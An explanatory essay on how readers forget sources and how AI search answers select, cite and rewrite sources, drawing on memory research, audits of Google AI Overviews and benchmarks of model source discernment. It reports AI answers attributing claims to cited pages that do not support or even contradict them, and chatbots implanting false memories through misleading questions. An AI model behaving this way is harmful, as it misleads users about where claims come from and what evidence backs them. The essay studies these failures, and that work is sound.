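According to the source-monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay published in 1993, people infer a memory's origin from its other features rather than from a stored label. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) lists these features as perceptual details, time and place, feelings, and traces of the person's own thinking. This process of inference, called source monitoring, is harder than recognizing a claim as one you have met before.

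Suppose a woman remembers that magnesium helps with migraines and wonders who told her. If she can picture a leaflet and the chairs in a waiting room, she will probably credit her clinic. If she remembers being irritated by a sales pitch, she will suspect an advertisement. If she remembers puzzling over her own headache diary, she may decide she worked it out herself. Any of these clues can mislead her, since she might have read the advertisement on her phone in the waiting room.

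When people remember too little to tell one source from another, they rely on how familiar a claim feels or how easily it comes to mind, and they make more mistakes. They may not notice, because confidence in these judgments is only weakly related to accuracy.

### A prediction about answers in one voice

A hospital's site and a forum thread look and sound different, which helps readers with source monitoring, or remembering where a claim came from. An AI assistant presents claims from both in the same voice and layout, so readers have fewer cues to tell the memories apart.

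If the framework is right, people who read many claims in one uniform voice should later find it harder to remember which source each claim came from. This should hold even when the answer names its sources, because a name in a line of text gives readers less to remember than a page with its own look. Readers might also mix up the sources within an answer and credit the hospital with the forum's tip. They may still remember clearly that an assistant told them the claim, which would give them a reason to trust it after they have forgotten the source that was a reason to doubt it.

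This prediction comes from the theory, not from an experiment. The effect could be small, because posts in a social media feed already share one layout, and someone who glances at a web page for ten seconds may not notice much about how it looks. A direct test would show people the same claims either on the original pages or in a single answer that names the same sources, then ask a week later where each claim came from.

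### The rise and fall of the sleeper effect

Psychologists began studying how people forget sources because of a puzzling result from the Second World War. Carl Hovland and two colleagues compared American soldiers who had watched an Army propaganda film with soldiers who hadn't. The two groups' opinions differed more nine weeks after the film than five days after it, although persuasion usually wears off. The researchers called this increase a sleeper effect. They suggested that soldiers had at first discounted the film because of who made it, then forgotten the source faster than the content.

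In 1951 Hovland and Weiss tested this idea with articles from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources, including the one about atomic submarines. The trustworthy sources were more persuasive at first but later lost much of their advantage. Most participants could still name the source when asked, so they hadn't forgotten it. Hovland and his colleagues proposed instead that the source and the message become dissociated, so that people "remember what was said without thinking about who said it".

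Kelman and Hovland checked this in 1953 by reminding some participants of the source just before the delayed test. If the source was still in memory, a reminder should bring the discount back. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004), Kumkale and Albarracín recalculated the results of both experiments on a common scale. The figures below show how far agreement with an untrustworthy source changed between the first and delayed tests.

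| Experiment | Topic or condition | Change, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovland and Weiss | Movie theaters | +0.13 | −0.26 to 0.52 |
| Hovland and Weiss | Antihistamines | +0.14 | −0.26 to 0.53 |
| Hovland and Weiss | Atomic submarines | +0.28 | −0.08 to 0.64 |
| Hovland and Weiss | Steel shortage | +0.32 | −0.11 to 0.75 |
| Kelman and Hovland | No reminder of the source | +0.11 | −0.19 to 0.41 |
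| Kelman and Hovland | Reminder of the source | −0.21 | −0.56 to 0.14 |

Agreement rose in all five cases without a reminder and fell in the one with a reminder, as the dissociation account predicts. But every interval includes zero, so none of these results is convincing on its own. The average experiment in this field had only 27 people in the group that received a reason for doubt, too few to detect a small effect.

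Later researchers had trouble finding any increase. A 1973 review advised giving up on the effect, and in 1974 Gillig and Greenwald found no increase in seven tests with 656 people. Gruder and colleagues produced the effect in 1978. Their participants read an argument against the four-day work week, underlined its main points, and only then saw a note saying its conclusion was false. In most earlier experiments, people had learned about the source before they read the message.

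*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues, 1988) reports 16 experiments designed to learn which details mattered. The 478 participants read dozens of short messages on a computer in sessions of up to an hour. Some messages praised invented brands, and participants learned that the praise came from either the magazine Consumer Reports or the manufacturer. Others argued for or against a policy, such as statehood for Puerto Rico.

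Five of 26 tests found a statistically significant sleeper effect, and in four of those five the reason for doubt came after the message. The average effect was 0.065 standard deviations when the reason for doubt came after the message, and −0.016 when it came before or alongside. Even the larger average is tiny, and individual successes were hard to repeat. One experiment found an effect of 0.31 when the source appeared two screens after the message, but a near-exact repetition found only 0.04. The delays also lasted only a few screens, so they poorly represent the weeks over which people forget where they read something.

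A seventeenth experiment addressed that weakness by repeating the four-day-week study with a six-week delay. Agreement changed by −0.08 when the disclaimer came first and rose by 0.30 when it followed the full 1,000-word message. Kumkale and Albarracín report that only about 8% of the participants who saw the disclaimer last could recall it after six weeks.

### When the effect appears, and why

Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that a sleeper effect appears reliably under three conditions: people note the important arguments in a message, receive the reason for doubt afterwards, and then immediately rate the communicator's trustworthiness. Kumkale and Albarracín reached similar conclusions from 72 sets of results. Agreement rose more over time when the message was persuasive on its own and the reason for doubt was strong enough to cancel the message's effect at first. It also rose more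 when the reason for doubt came after the message and when people were able or motivated to think about the arguments.

Pratkanis and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call differential decay. The message and the reason to doubt it push opinion in opposite directions, but the effect of the reason for doubt fades faster. In an invented example, an article raises a reader's opinion by 10 points and a disclaimer lowers it by 10, so the opinion doesn't appear to change. Six weeks later, the article still adds 5 points, but the disclaimer subtracts only 2. The reader's opinion is now 3 points higher than before they read either, although they have learned nothing new since.

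This explanation requires the message and the doubt to be separate in memory. Someone who knows from the start that an article comes from a quack is already on guard and may hardly attend to the arguments, which leaves less of a persuasive message to resurface. *The continued influence effect and situation models* uses similar reasoning about news reports. The researchers expected that if people learned early that an informant was unreliable, the doubt would shape their whole mental picture of the event. If people learned it late, the researchers expected them to store the doubt separately and its link to the story to weaken within 45 minutes.

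The order matters for AI search because the answer typically comes before its links. A reader might accept a plausible tip, click the link, discover an anonymous forum and dismiss the tip. This sequence is the most likely to produce a sleeper effect, so the tip could later regain some of its influence. Naming the source at the start of the answer should protect readers for longer. This is an inference, because the experiments did not test AI answers, but evidence on warning labels is consistent with it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings on fake news helped only briefly. It describes how a person might see a "disputed" tag on an article, then get the same article from a friend without the tag and believe it.

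### How much of the discount lasts

Across all 72 sets of results, agreement with messages that came with a reason for doubt rose by 0.08 standard deviations between the first test and the later one. Opinions rose by the same amount among people who had received no message, so the typical increase wasn't a true sleeper effect. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Researchers call this pattern a relative sleeper effect, in which the gap between good and bad sources narrows mainly because the good ones lose their extra influence.

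The two changes together close the gap by 0.29 standard deviations in a little over two weeks. In the later meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, credible sources started with an advantage of about 0.35. The two analyses drew on different sets of experiments, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable estimate of the remaining advantage. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the initial gap disappears within weeks.

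*Source memory for advertisements* found a similar pattern with short product claims. The label "advertisement" strongly affected how credible people found a claim when they first read it, but had a much smaller effect at a later test. Average credibility also fell between the two. Together, these changes mean that claims from the trusted testing source must have lost credibility, whether or not the advertisements gained any.

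If readers treat an AI summary as a credible source, the effect of laundering should shrink over the following weeks. Belief in the summary's claims would decline, while belief among people who saw the dubious original would stay level or rise slightly. That decline would come too late for someone who acts on the advice the same evening.

A reader who saw the original page also has an advantage that the average figures don't show. If Kelman and Hovland were right, a reminder of the source can revive the reader's doubts about the claim, because the source is still somewhere in memory. A friend might provide that reminder by asking, "Wasn't that the site with the miracle cures?" The question can't help someone who read only a summary that never named the site.

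Kumkale and Albarracín also compared messages from credible sources with messages that gave no source, and found them equally persuasive. They presume that participants assumed an unnamed source was credible. This seems to conflict with the advertising research, in which people rated unsourced product claims about as low as claims labeled as advertising. The persuasion experiments used texts that averaged about 500 words and five arguments, and people may be more willing to trust an unsourced text with that much argument than an unsourced slogan. Many AI answers look more like the longer texts. If this explanation is right, dropping a bad source could raise belief by nearly as much as replacing it with a good one, and losing source cues would matter more than the advertising study suggests.

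### When people remember the source and forget the argument

Research on the sleeper effect long assumed that people forget the source of a message faster than its arguments. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, point out that people can also remember the source and forget the arguments. Many middle-aged Americans remember that Michael Dukakis was governor of Massachusetts, but few could repeat what he said about prison reform.

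In their first experiment, 215 students judged advertisements for an invented party in a campus election. Some saw strong proposals, such as financial support for students with good grades, from candidates who lacked credibility. The rest saw weak proposals from credible candidates. One weak proposal was to put online cameras in the registrar's office so students could check the line from home. After giving their first opinion, the students answered questions about either the proposals or the candidates, which directed their attention to one or the other. They gave a second opinion about 45 minutes later.

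When students concentrated on the arguments, the usual sleeper effect appeared, and strong proposals from poor candidates became more persuasive. When they concentrated on the candidates, weak proposals from credible candidates gained support. Recall accounted for the difference, as opinions followed whichever the students remembered better, the candidates or the arguments. The same pattern appeared in two more experiments, one of which used another topic and a two-week delay.

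An AI answer can be a weak message from a source that readers consider credible. For example, an assistant may recommend a supplement and disclose that the evidence is a single small trial. A reader who notices the weakness will be unimpressed at first, but a month later might remember only that the assistant recommended the supplement. Borrowed credibility would then grow with time, whereas the average figures suggest that it declines. Which outcome is more common probably depends on whether people pay more attention to the assistant or to its reasons. The experiments can't settle that, because the researchers controlled what participants paid attention to.

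### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes one explanation, that a person may recognize a statement, forget where they first saw it, and credit it to a better source. Other explanations don't depend on this mistake. A repeated statement is easier to process or feels familiar, and people take that ease or familiarity as a sign of truth.

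If forgetting the source drives the effect, the effect should grow as people forget more, whereas if ease or familiarity drives it, it should be strongest soon after the first reading. *The Trajectory of Truth* compared delays ranging from none to a month and found the effect at every delay, but it shrank as the delay grew. Forgetting the source therefore can't be the main cause of the effect in general, though it may still add to belief when the reader distrusted the first source.

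Repetition can also lead readers to count the same evidence more than once. In the earlier worked example, a reader gave a claim a 20% chance of being true, and a forum post raised this to about 24%. Suppose the reader then meets the claim in four AI answers that all rely on the same post. The answers add no evidence, so belief should stay at about 24%. A reader who has lost track of the sources might treat the post and the four answers as independent and multiply the odds by 1.25 for each. The odds would go from 0.25 to about 0.76, which is a probability of 43%. The rise from 24% to 43% comes entirely from failing to notice that the five claims share one origin, since the reader gives the assistant no extra trust.

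Research on repetition has mostly studied simpler situations than that of a reader who doubts a claim on a forum in March and sees it again in an AI answer in April. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* collected about 360 results. In 287 of them, participants saw no indication of whether the statement was true when they first encountered it, and they saw a sign that it was false in only 40. Only 41 results involved a delay of more than a week.

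### Forgetting what came from the AI

People may also forget that an AI was involved. Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 people to think of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write one sentence about each. Participants worked alone on some ideas and sentences and used a chatbot for others. A week later they looked at 60 sentences, a third of which were about problems they had never worked on. For each sentence they recognized, they decided whether the idea and the sentence were their own work or had involved the AI.

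People were most confused about where an idea came from when they and the AI had shared the work. Compared with work that was entirely their own, their odds of identifying the source correctly were 95% lower when the AI had helped with the idea and they had written the sentence, and 86% lower when the idea was theirs and the AI had helped with the sentence. These are reductions in odds, and accuracy falls by less. If people were right 90% of the time about their own work (an invented figure), their odds would be 9 to 1. A 95% reduction gives odds of 0.45 to 1, or about 31% correct, and an 86% reduction gives about 56%.

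People did better when the AI had helped with both steps, but not as well as when they had done all the work themselves. They also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

The source-monitoring framework predicts this pattern. A person who writes a sentence about a chatbot's idea remembers the mental effort, which is normally a good sign that an idea was their own. Something similar could happen to a student who reads an AI summary and rewrites it as notes. A claim that the summary took from a forum could end up feeling like the student's own knowledge, which few people think to discount. But the participants in this experiment were producing ideas, not reading other people's claims, and they had to distinguish only between themselves and a chatbot. Someone who only reads an answer has less reason to mistake it for their own work. The experiment also didn't cover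 the websites behind an AI answer, which matter more for laundering.

People can misjudge where an opinion came from even without a long delay. Shoppers in an experiment by Wang and colleagues ranked AI summaries below customer reviews and mostly sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was more influential than the reviews about twice as often as shoppers ranked it higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that more warnings about AI may not help such people, because they are already skeptical and don't realize the summary has influenced them.

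### False memories of events

Several experiments show that AI systems can change what people remember about an event. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) builds on Elizabeth Loftus's eyewitness research, which found that the wording of a question could change how fast people thought a car had been going. Participants watched a video of an armed robbery, and a chatbot then interviewed some of them. One misleading question was about a security camera near where the robbers had parked their car, although there had been no car, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*. About a third of the people who got such questions later remembered the robbers arriving by car, and the false memory was still there a week later.

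Written material can have a similar effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which misleading AI-generated material led people to form false memories. Conversation with a misleading chatbot had the strongest effect and also made people less confident in their accurate memories. The experiment tested only immediate recall. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they examined how an AI-generated police report affected people's memory of the incident and whether safeguards could help.

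These experiments test memory of an event, not memory of a source. A witness who remembers a car that wasn't at the robbery may still know that a chatbot mentioned it. The misleading details were also plain errors that the AI introduced, not claims it passed on from a source. Participants had seen an accurate version first, which should have helped them resist the errors. A person who asks a search engine about an unfamiliar illness usually has no accurate version to compare with the answer, so these results may understate how easily people accept a false claim.

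A researcher quoted in the MIT Media Lab article describes something closer to laundering. He says nobody needs to build a fake copy of the New York Times website to borrow the newspaper's authority, because "you just have to convince people they read something there in the past". This false memory would give a claim the newspaper's credibility even though the newspaper never published it. To test for it, researchers would have to ask people where they had read a claim as well as whether they believed it.

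## Which sources AI search answers draw on

Readers who forget a source, or never see it, depend on the summarizer to have chosen a good one. Google says its Overviews show only information that high-quality results support. Outsiders can test part of that claim by sending Google thousands of queries, recording the pages that each Overview cites, and comparing them with the ordinary search results for the same query. The findings of audits published in 2026 differ on which set of pages is better.

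### Two audits with opposite results

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that AI Overviews cited a smaller share of high-credibility sites and a larger share of low-credibility ones than ordinary search results did. They ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries, about 12,000 in 2024 and the same ones again in 2025. The credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates media outlets as high, medium or low. Both differences were statistically significant, but with 2.8 million search results, even a small difference would be significant.

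Xu and colleagues found the opposite. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches trending in the United States, of which 7,583 produced an Overview. They scored websites from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines many ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.000 on this scale, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the other links on the first page of results. The cited sites had the higher average in all 19 topics, from science to fashion.

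Google describes Overviews as backed by top web results, yet 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page. These extra sources scored slightly better on average (0.758) than cited sites that were also on the first page (0.724), and far fewer of them were social media posts or videos. But readers who ignore the Overview's links won't find these sites in the results further down the page.

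### Why the results differ

Xu and colleagues suggest that rating sites by category is too coarse. Aral and colleagues merged "medium" and "low" into a single low-credibility group, so a site with patchy accuracy counted the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, used the same rating service but reported the lowest category separately. They asked Google what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up, was known for. Sites rated medium or low made up 11.4% of the rated sources in Overviews, 10.6% in ordinary results and 15.0% in Google's Gemini chatbot. Sites rated low made up only 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.6% respectively, so nearly all of these questionable sources were rated medium.

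Coarse categories can't be the whole explanation, though. When Xu and colleagues scored their own data with Media Bias/Fact Check's accuracy ratings, Overviews still scored higher, 0.696 to 0.590. Those ratings have more than two levels, so this wasn't an exact repeat of the earlier method, but it used the same rating service and produced the opposite result.

The ordinary search results probably matter more. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 41.4% of first-page links led to user-generated content on sites such as YouTube and Facebook, compared with 14.2% of links in Overviews. About half of the searches were about sports, which attract many clips and fan posts. Aral and colleagues mostly used stored questions from Google, Microsoft and Quora, for which ordinary search may return better pages.

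Another check by Xu and colleagues fits this explanation. When they repeated the comparison using only sites that a second set of ratings also covered, both averages rose above 0.82 on the original measure, and the Overviews' lead shrank to 0.008. They found no significant difference on a third measure, based on how news sites link to one another. Overviews may therefore score well mainly because they cite fewer social media posts, rather than because they choose better publishers.

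Timing could also explain part of the difference between the two audits. Aral and colleagues finished collecting results in November 2025, four months before Xu and colleagues started, and Google may have improved how it selects sources in between. The audits also used different queries, so comparing them can't show whether it did.

Many of the pages had no score. Aral and colleagues had ratings for only about a fifth of the sites, because the service they used concentrates on media outlets. Xu and colleagues could score 60.4% of the links in Overviews and 48.6% of those on the first page. If the unscored links in Overviews averaged 0.40, about the same as Facebook, the unscored first-page links would have to average about 0.59 to erase the Overviews' lead. That is possible, since many unscored links led to companies' own websites, which can be good sources on their own products. Aral and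 colleagues' result could reverse even more easily, because about four-fifths of their sites were unrated.

The answer also depends on how far down the page a reader would have looked. When Xu and colleagues compared Overviews with only the first link, or only the first three, the ordinary results had the higher average. This comparison matters most for the filtering view and is closer to what people do, since those who click at all mostly choose from the top few links.

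If summaries also make readers more trusting, slightly better sources wouldn't be enough to offset the added trust. In the earlier example with invented numbers, summaries had to remove about two-thirds of false claims to do that. Overviews contained about two-thirds less user-generated content than the first page of search results, but much of that content may have been true or harmless.

### Health questions

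Google says it sets a higher standard for health topics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Overviews in September 2026 with 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations that OpenAI created to test chatbots. The study compared the pages that each Overview cited with the top five ordinary search results. Software checked each page for six marks of credibility, such as whether a qualified author or institution stood behind it and whether it disclosed its funding.

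Ordinary search results did better than AI Overviews on four of the six measures, with no clear difference on the other two. All the gaps were small, at most 0.19 standard deviations. Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while ordinary results included more academic health systems and government services. Replacing the Cleveland Clinic with WebMD is a modest drop in source quality, much smaller than replacing it with an anonymous forum.

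| Audit | Searches | Collected | Compared with | Better sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | General questions, 243 countries | 2024 and 2025 | First page | Ordinary results |
| Grossman and colleagues | Questions about US politicians | Late 2025 | First page | Ordinary results, slightly |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US searches | March–April 2026 | First page | Overviews |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending US searches | March–April 2026 | Top three links | Ordinary results |
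| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | September 2026 | Top five links | Ordinary results, slightly |

Together, the audits give little support to the filtering view. Overviews seem to screen out much of the social media content that fills the first page of search results for trending topics, but their sources are no better than the few links people are most likely to open, and perhaps slightly worse. The audits don't support the most alarming version of the laundering view either, because thoroughly disreputable sites are rare both among the pages Overviews cite and in ordinary search results.

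Some Overviews cite no sources. In the health audit, this was true of 9% of Overviews, and of 18% for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk. Aral and colleagues found that in 2025 only half of the Overviews about Covid showed references, compared with 92% on other subjects.

### Publishers that stay out

A summarizer can cite only pages it has permission to use. Grossman and colleagues noticed that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, the New York Times and the journal Nature, although both Overviews and ordinary search regularly did. All 21 had used a Google setting to opt out of having their pages used for Gemini. Google says this setting doesn't affect Overviews, but Overviews also cited opted-out sites less often than ordinary search did. If reputable publishers are more likely than others to opt out, the remaining pages will be worse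 on average, however well the system ranks them.

Other companies' systems draw on different sources. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 100 questions to 12 systems and used a language model to score 3,996 of the resulting pages on eight qualities, including factual accuracy and how badly advertisements got in the way. OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first overall and on six of the eight qualities. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a search tool called Tavily had the lowest overall scores, and ordinary Google search ranked somewhere in the middle. A general claim that AI search has better or worse sources than ordinary search is therefore likely to be wrong about some products. One of the researchers also works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the study.

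### Good sources, unsupported claims

Cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked in Overviews. In most of these cases, no cited page mentioned the claim, and in about a quarter, a cited page contradicted it. One Overview stated that Artemis II orbits the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

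The true rate may be lower because the software couldn't read social media posts, and live information such as weather forecasts had often changed by the time it fetched the page. If social media posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Cited pages supported every claim in 42% of the Overviews, but fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%.

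The credibility of the cited sites made little difference to whether they supported the claims, so better sources would solve only part of the problem. Suppose that 90% of claims cite a reliable page (an invented figure) and that cited pages support their claims 89% of the time, whether or not they are reliable. Then about 80% of claims have a reliable page that supports them. Replacing every unreliable page would raise this to 89%, but the other 11% of claims would still lack support. Those claims might mislead readers more than before, because all of them would now cite reputable sources.

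Even when the source page is excellent, the model may add a detail from its training or combine two pages into a statement found in neither. Averaging the credibility of all the citations can also hide the one page that matters. Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua a few hours before it took place. The Overview stated that Paul had won. It cited several sources, but the only one that reported his win was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

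The health audit found much weaker support. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages backed only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A fifth of all the statements in the Overviews were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

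By contrast, health was the best-supported category in the audit by Xu and colleagues, with support for 94.8% of claims. That figure came from only 74 Overviews on trending searches, whereas the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's circumstances in detail. Agnoli and colleagues also used a stricter test, looking for support in the pages attached to each statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the Overview. The two teams used different software to judge support as well. The rate for ordinary health searches could lie anywhere between the two figures.

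An unsupported claim may still be true, so Agnoli and colleagues also graded the answers against criteria that physicians had written for each question. Overviews told people to seek care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of emergencies. But where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews made one. Answers whose citations supported them well were no more accurate than the others, and answers without citations scored about the same as answers with them.

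One possible explanation is that the model writes much of the answer from what it learned in training and adds the citations afterwards. Agnoli and colleagues can't confirm this, and they mention other explanations, such as health websites that are out of date. If the first explanation is right, the links in an Overview don't always show where a claim came from. A reader who sees a famous hospital's name might then trust a sentence that has no connection to the hospital, and comparing the Overview with the hospital's page would not reveal the real source.

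### Conspiracy theories

Average quality is also a poor guide to the searches most likely to bring up dubious claims. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) presents an audit by Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam, who collected Google results for a week in January 2026. They searched for "chemtrails", the belief that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret program to change the weather, and "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that some people see as a plot to monitor and control residents.

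Overviews usually rejected the conspiracy theories, but often just called them misinformation without explaining why they were wrong. They did worse on 15-minute cities, where 12.5% of Overviews presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For a search comparing 15-minute cities with "smart cities control", the Overview attributed the concern about control to "critics" and did not indicate that part of the backlash came from a conspiracy theory. A reader who found the same concern in a conspiracy theorist's post would have had more reason to doubt it.

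Searching for a phrase such as "15 minute city segregation", which hints that the person already believes the theory, produced noticeably different answers from searching for the neutral "15-minute cities". Google responded that Overviews, like ordinary search, are meant to match web content to the words in a query. That may be reasonable for most searches, but it means people who start with a false belief are more likely to get an answer built around it.

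Chemtrails are an older theory, and Google had already pushed down problematic results about them after researchers complained in 2015. Its filters may therefore work best on false claims that are already notorious. Newer claims have had less scrutiny, and people who want AI systems to repeat a falsehood, including state propagandists, may find it easiest to succeed with them. Ordinary search was not a safe alternative, because the same conspiratorial searches returned links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. Readers could at least see that these sources were YouTube videos and Facebook posts.

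### Pages that an AI wrote

Some of the pages that AI search tools cite are written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages they checked. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

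The real share is probably higher. In a test, Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. Almost all of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most cited websites, which included Wikipedia and many government sites. Readers are less likely to recognize the other sites, so even a visible link might not make them cautious.

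AI-written pages aren't necessarily wrong, and Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether these were. They also didn't examine ordinary search results, which may contain just as many AI-written pages. Such pages pose a particular risk of laundering because they may already be summaries of other sources. If a content site uses AI to turn a forum post into an article, the article may already have dropped any sign that the post was a joke, that its author was anonymous or that the replies were skeptical before an assistant searches for it. The assistant may then cite the article accurately, with a working link, but that link will take even a careful reader only to the article.

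## How language models weigh and rewrite their sources

When a search returns both a hospital's page and a forum thread, the answer depends on how much weight the model gives each. If the model gives the forum less weight, readers lose less when the answer doesn't name it.

Suppose, for example, that half of the claims a summarizer reads come from good sources and are true 95% of the time, while the other half come from poor sources and are true 50% of the time. If the summarizer repeats everything, about 73% of the claims in its answers will be true. That share rises to 80% if it repeats only half of the claims from poor sources, and to 91% if it repeats only a tenth of them. At 91%, readers could usually do without source cues.

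### Testing whether an outlet's name matters

A model's source discernment is the degree to which it gives more weight to reliable sources than to unreliable ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured it with a benchmark called Learn2Discern, which they ran on 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials. Each trial has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973.
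2. Multiply the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3 to make a claim, so that about four claims in five are false.
3. Tell the model that a named news outlet gave this answer, and ask, "What do you think now?"
4. Measure how far the model's second answer is from its first.

The 132 outlets had reliability scores that combined ratings from several organizations. Half were rated reliable and half unreliable, with the same mix of popular and obscure outlets in each half.

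Suppose a model is asked how many countries there are in Africa. The true answer is 54, and the model first answers 50. It is then told that a highly reliable outlet gave the answer as 27, and it changes its answer to 40, an update of 10. In a matching trial, an unreliable outlet makes the same claim. A discerning model should move less, perhaps to 47, an update of 3. Source discernment is the rank correlation between update size and outlet reliability. A score of 0 means reliability made no difference, and 1 means more reliable outlets always produced larger updates.

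For all 13 models, the correlation between an outlet's reliability and how far the model moved its estimate was between 0.02 and 0.06. These correlations may understate the effect, because they pool questions with very different scales. An update of 1,000 is tiny for a country's population but huge for its teacher-to-pupil ratio. But the result was similar when two outlets made the same claim about the same question, which avoids this problem. Models moved further for the more reliable outlet only 51% or 52% of the time, with ties counting as half. An outlet's popularity correlated about twice as strongly with the size of the update as its reliability did (0.07 against 0.03), though both correlations were very weak.

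The benchmark also measures truth discernment, a model's tendency to change its answer more when a claim would make the answer more accurate. In the example, the model's first answer was off by 4 and the outlet's claim was off by 27, so the claim's improvement score is 4 − 27 = −23. A correct claim of 54 would score 4 − 0 = 4. Truth discernment is calculated as the rank correlation between improvement scores and the size of the updates. It ranged from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5.

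This measure is rather harsh. A model that always moved halfway toward a claim would move by 2 for the correct claim and by 11.5 for the false one, because the false one is further away. It would therefore appear to favor false claims even though it treated both the same way. A score near zero may hide some resistance to false claims. Still, when a model's first answer was wrong and it changed that answer, it moved away from the truth slightly more often than toward it.

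Newer and larger models mostly did better on truth discernment but showed no consistent gain in source discernment. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, truth discernment rose from 0.08 to 0.22, while source discernment fell from 0.06 to 0.03. GPT-5 also kept a correct first answer 92% of the time when an outlet contradicted it. A model like this can use what it learned in training to protect readers from a false claim, whoever made it. However, models handled outside claims best on the question sets where their first answers were already most accurate, and were least able to screen claims on the subjects where they most needed to search.

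### Why reliability has so little influence

The models could have failed because they misjudged the outlets or because they didn't act on their judgments. Ashkinaze and colleagues separated these explanations by asking models to rate each outlet from 0 to 1 before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the professional scores, so they were informative but far from perfect. The size of the models' updates correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and only 0.09 with the professional scores. The models therefore seem to have both misjudged some outlets and failed to act fully on their judgments.

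Asking for a rating first did improve source discernment, since 0.09 is higher than any model scored with the basic prompt. Other instructions helped in different ways:

- Asking whether the original answer was correct made models better at keeping correct answers.
- Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved truth discernment.
- Telling models to update as Bayes' rule recommends improved source discernment, but they also changed their answers too readily and gave up more correct ones.

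The researchers recommend that search assistants include such instructions, which are easy to add. But the gains are modest, and a company would have to choose which kind of error it most wanted to reduce.

One objection is that the models may have been sensibly cautious, since they had only the user's word that an outlet had said something, and a careful person might ignore hearsay whatever the outlet's reputation. To test this, the researchers told two models that the outlet's claim came from the models' own web search, but this did not improve source discernment.

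A more serious limitation is that every source was a news outlet. A model that treats two newspapers alike on a question about teacher-to-pupil ratios might still distinguish an encyclopedia from a work of fiction. In a survey that accompanied the benchmark, 96% of 144 American chatbot users agreed that a chatbot should be influenced more by reliable sources.

### Recognizing a bad source and copying it anyway

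The SMeL Test, which Ahdritz and Kleiman published in 2025, uses much starker contrasts. Its documents imitate sources that range from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial writing. The documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Each carries a web address or a note that its source is unknown, and the prompt tells the model to disregard untrustworthy sources.

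The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer to a question, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give different answers, such as annual budgets of $11 billion and $9.5 billion for the same agency, and the model should choose the reliable one. In the third, the model writes a factual summary from one document of each kind and should leave out details that appear only in the unreliable one.

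| How often models failed | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered from fan fiction when no other source had the answer | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Did not give Britannica's answer when fan fiction contradicted it | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Used a fan fiction detail in a summary, alongside Britannica | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |
| Used a Reddit detail in a summary, alongside Britannica | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.3% |

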